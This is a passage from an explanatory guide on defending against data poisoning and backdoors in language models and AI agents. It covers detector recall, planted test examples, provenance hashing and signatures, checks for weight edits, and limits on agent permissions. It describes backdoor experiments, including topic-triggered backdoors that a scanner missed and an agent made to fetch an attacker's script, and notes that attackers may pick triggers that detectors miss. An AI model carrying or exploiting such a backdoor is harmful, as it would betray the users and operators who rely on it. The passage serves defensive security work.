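Some investigations end without an answer, and the decision then depends on what the model will be able to do. If a backdoor in a booking agent could cost the company $10 million, a 14% probability of a backdoor means an expected loss of $1.4 million, which would justify several extra training runs. The same alarm about a model that only suggests titles for holiday photos may not justify a week's work.

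A retrained model has to go through all the checks again. Finding one set of poisoned examples doesn't rule out a second, and an attacker who got into the pipeline once may still have access.

### When a pass means very little

The figure of 0.2% after a pass assumes that the test has 80% recall on whatever trigger the attacker chose. More generally, if π is the probability of tampering before the test, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the probability after a pass is

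π(1 − *r*) / [ π(1 − *r*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*) ]

Suppose the test's developers measured its recall on rare-string triggers, but this attacker used a topic as the trigger. The test flags 5% of models with topic triggers, the same rate as for clean models, so a pass gives no information and the probability stays at 1%. If attackers are split evenly between rare strings and topics, the average recall is 42.5%, and a pass lowers the probability to about 0.6%.

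Microsoft's scanner caught most models with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, but none of the models that Sun and colleagues had trained to react to a whole kind of task. A clean result is therefore good evidence against the first kind of backdoor but almost no evidence against the second. The scanner's average recall could also fall over time, since attackers who know that many companies use it have a reason to choose triggers it misses.

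Normal performance after release doesn't prove that a model is clean either. The NSA and its partners suggest that a slow decline in performance is more likely to come from drift, a gradual change in users' inputs, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. But a backdoor with a rare trigger may cause no measurable change until someone uses the trigger.

### Measuring recall with planted examples

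A team doesn't have to rely entirely on other people's recall figures. It can plant harmless test examples in a copy of its own data and count how many its checks catch. In the travel company's case, replies could end with the word "lighthouse" whenever a customer mentions a certain invented hotel. The procedure has five steps:

1. Someone who doesn't run the checks writes test examples of several kinds, with rare words, common topics and writing styles as triggers.
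2. That person adds them to a copy of the dataset and keeps a private list.
3. The team runs its normal checks on the copy, with the usual thresholds and the usual human reviewers.
4. It compares the examples it caught with the list.
5. It deletes the copy and any model trained on it, and confirms that no planted example has reached the real dataset.

If the checks catch 54 of 60 planted examples, the measured recall *r̂* is 90%. With *n* = 60 and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

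[ *r̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *r̂*(1 − *r̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

or roughly 80% to 95%.

That interval applies only to the kinds of example in the test, in the proportions planted. Suppose the test had 20 examples of each kind, and the checks caught all the rare words and common topics but only 14 of the writing styles. Recall for writing styles would be 70%, with an interval of 48% to 85%. If the attacker uses a writing style, the overall figure of 90% is much too high.

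The formula also assumes that the checks catch or miss each example independently. If all 60 planted examples shared one trigger and one response, a filter that found one would probably find the rest, and the test would be closer to one trial than to 60. But clustering methods need groups of similar examples, so planting 60 unrelated ones would underestimate how well those methods work. A reasonable compromise is to plant many small groups, each with its own trigger and response, and count how many groups the checks find.

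Step 3 includes the human reviewers because a flagged example often stays in the dataset if nobody recognises it as poison. If the filters flag 90% of the planted examples and reviewers approve half of those, the whole process removes only 45%.

Testing a scanner that looks for backdoors in finished models takes more work, because each backdoor must be planted in its own trial model. If the scanner caught all ten out of ten trial models, its true recall could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. A team that can build only ten trial models should vary the triggers as much as possible.

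### Judging a published detection rate

A team choosing a detector usually has only the developers' own results to go on. A few questions help in judging how far those results are likely to carry over:

- What poison rate did the developers test? A detector that works at 50%, the rate in the main test of Microsoft's scanner, may fail at 1%.
- How much trusted data does the detector need? A method that needs thousands of verified examples may cost more to set up than to run, and its trusted set has to resemble the data it will screen.
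- How did they set the threshold? Some researchers set it using the true poison rate, as in *The Privacy Fallacy*, which a buyer won't know.
- Did they test triggers that they had not used to develop the method? Microsoft argues that a meaningful test should make no assumptions about the trigger or the behaviour. Its own scanner used different weights for the two backdoors in its study, so it only partly meets this standard.
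- Did anyone try to defeat the detector while knowing how it works?
- How many clean datasets or models did it check? A handful is too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

The question about an informed attacker is the easiest to overlook, because a detector can do very well against older attacks. NIST describes two studies of defences against inputs that fool a finished model. One showed how to get around ten methods of detecting such inputs, and the other defeated 13 defences and recommended designing new attacks for each new defence. Neither study involved poisoned data, but they are a good reason to distrust a detector tested only against well-known attacks. A test by the detector's own developers is better than none, though they have little incentive to try as hard as an attacker would.

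Developers of a good method may still leave some of these questions unanswered. The team can then use planted examples to measure what is missing, but not how well the detector would work against a skilled attacker.

### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

A team can also make tampering less likely by limiting how many people are able to insert poison. The NSA and its partners recommend storing a cryptographic hash of the data. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single letter of the file gives a different hash. If the travel company hashes its 10,000 exchanges when they arrive and someone later replaces 100 of them, a new hash won't match the stored one. Hashing each exchange separately also shows which ones changed. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so hashes for a million examples take up only 32 megabytes.

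An insider who can change the data may be able to change the stored hashes too. Digital signatures make this harder, because only someone with the secret signing key can produce a valid signature. The agencies recommend signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the new version. They also recommend keeping a record of changes that people can add to but not alter, so that no single person can manipulate the data without leaving a trace. If the database fails its certificate check when a training run starts, they advise stopping the run and auditing the whole database.

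Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of a list of web links. The NSA and its partners warn that the owner of a linked site may let its address expire, and whoever buys the address then controls what the dataset's users download. They estimate that buying enough addresses to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the list's curator published a hash of each original file, users can reject any file that has changed.

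None of this shows that the data was clean in the first place. A contractor who writes 100 poisoned examples can sign all 100 correctly. But after an alarm, the company can use the signatures to identify whose other work to check, which in the earlier example would narrow the search from the whole dataset to 4,000 examples. Contractors may also be less likely to poison data if they know that the company can trace their work.

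Certificates from providers have a similar weakness. The NSA and its partners suggest requiring dataset and model providers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, but a provider that has never looked for poisoned data could honestly sign such a certificate. Evidence of how the provider filtered its data and how well the filters worked would be more useful, and the agencies say providers should ideally be able to supply it.

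### Fewer sources and fewer people with access

Each additional source is another place for poison to enter. Suppose each source has a 0.5% chance of containing poison, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *k* sources contains some is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*k*

which is about 9.5% for 20 sources and 2.5% for five. Dropping 15 sources therefore cuts the odds of poisoning to about a quarter, nearly as much as a pass from the test at the start of this section. Unlike the test, it also works against triggers that no detector can find. The real benefit depends on which sources go. Dropping 15 carefully edited reference works and keeping an open forum would achieve little.

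The NSA and its partners advise protecting data against insiders as soon as it arrives. A team can do this by limiting who may change the training data or weights and requiring a second person to approve each change. The NSA and its partners also advise organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

Their guidance recommends anomaly detection before training, but calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and notes that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against. NIST explains that data-cleaning methods rely on poisoned examples usually differing from ordinary ones, and that an attacker may be able to avoid this difference. NIST also suggests protecting a dataset's integrity after cleaning so that nobody can add poison later. SecurityWeek reported that NIST's earlier guidance had warned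 that there was no foolproof way to protect AI systems.

The NSA and its partners suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them, but this advice now looks doubtful. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely reduced the success of their attacks, and Clarke and colleagues found that it could even create a backdoor. Adding clean data may still help against other kinds of poison, such as scattered false statements, but a team shouldn't count on it to remove a backdoor.

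### Protecting the model as well as the data

Signed data doesn't protect against someone who edits the weights directly. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the advice Microsoft gave on this threat in November 2026, after its experiment with fewer than ten edited neurons. An attacker could get the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models developed in-house are also at risk.

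Microsoft advises teams to check each saved version of a model against the base model it supposedly came from, before release and whenever they update it. Ordinary fine-tuning spreads changes across many weights, while an implanted backdoor tends to make large changes to a few. If fine-tuning changes all 500,000 neurons in a model by about the same amount, any ten of them account for 0.002% of the total squared change. If someone has changed ten of them 100 times as much as the others, those ten account for about 17%.

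This comparison probably wouldn't catch a backdoor learned from poisoned data, because the model learns it through ordinary training. A sudden concentration of changes could also have an innocent cause, such as a developer editing a fact. The comparison works only if the team has an authentic copy of the base model, which is why Microsoft emphasises records of where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos said "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

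Microsoft therefore also recommends limiting the damage a backdoored agent could do. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, run the code it writes in an isolated environment, and have restricted internet access. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. These limits matter most for coding agents, the target of the attacks that Minnich and colleagues describe. If the agent that Hu and colleagues studied could not reach unfamiliar servers, its backdoor could still make it try to fetch the attacker's script, but the download would fail. The blocked request would appear in the network logs, which might give the company its first sign of the backdoor.
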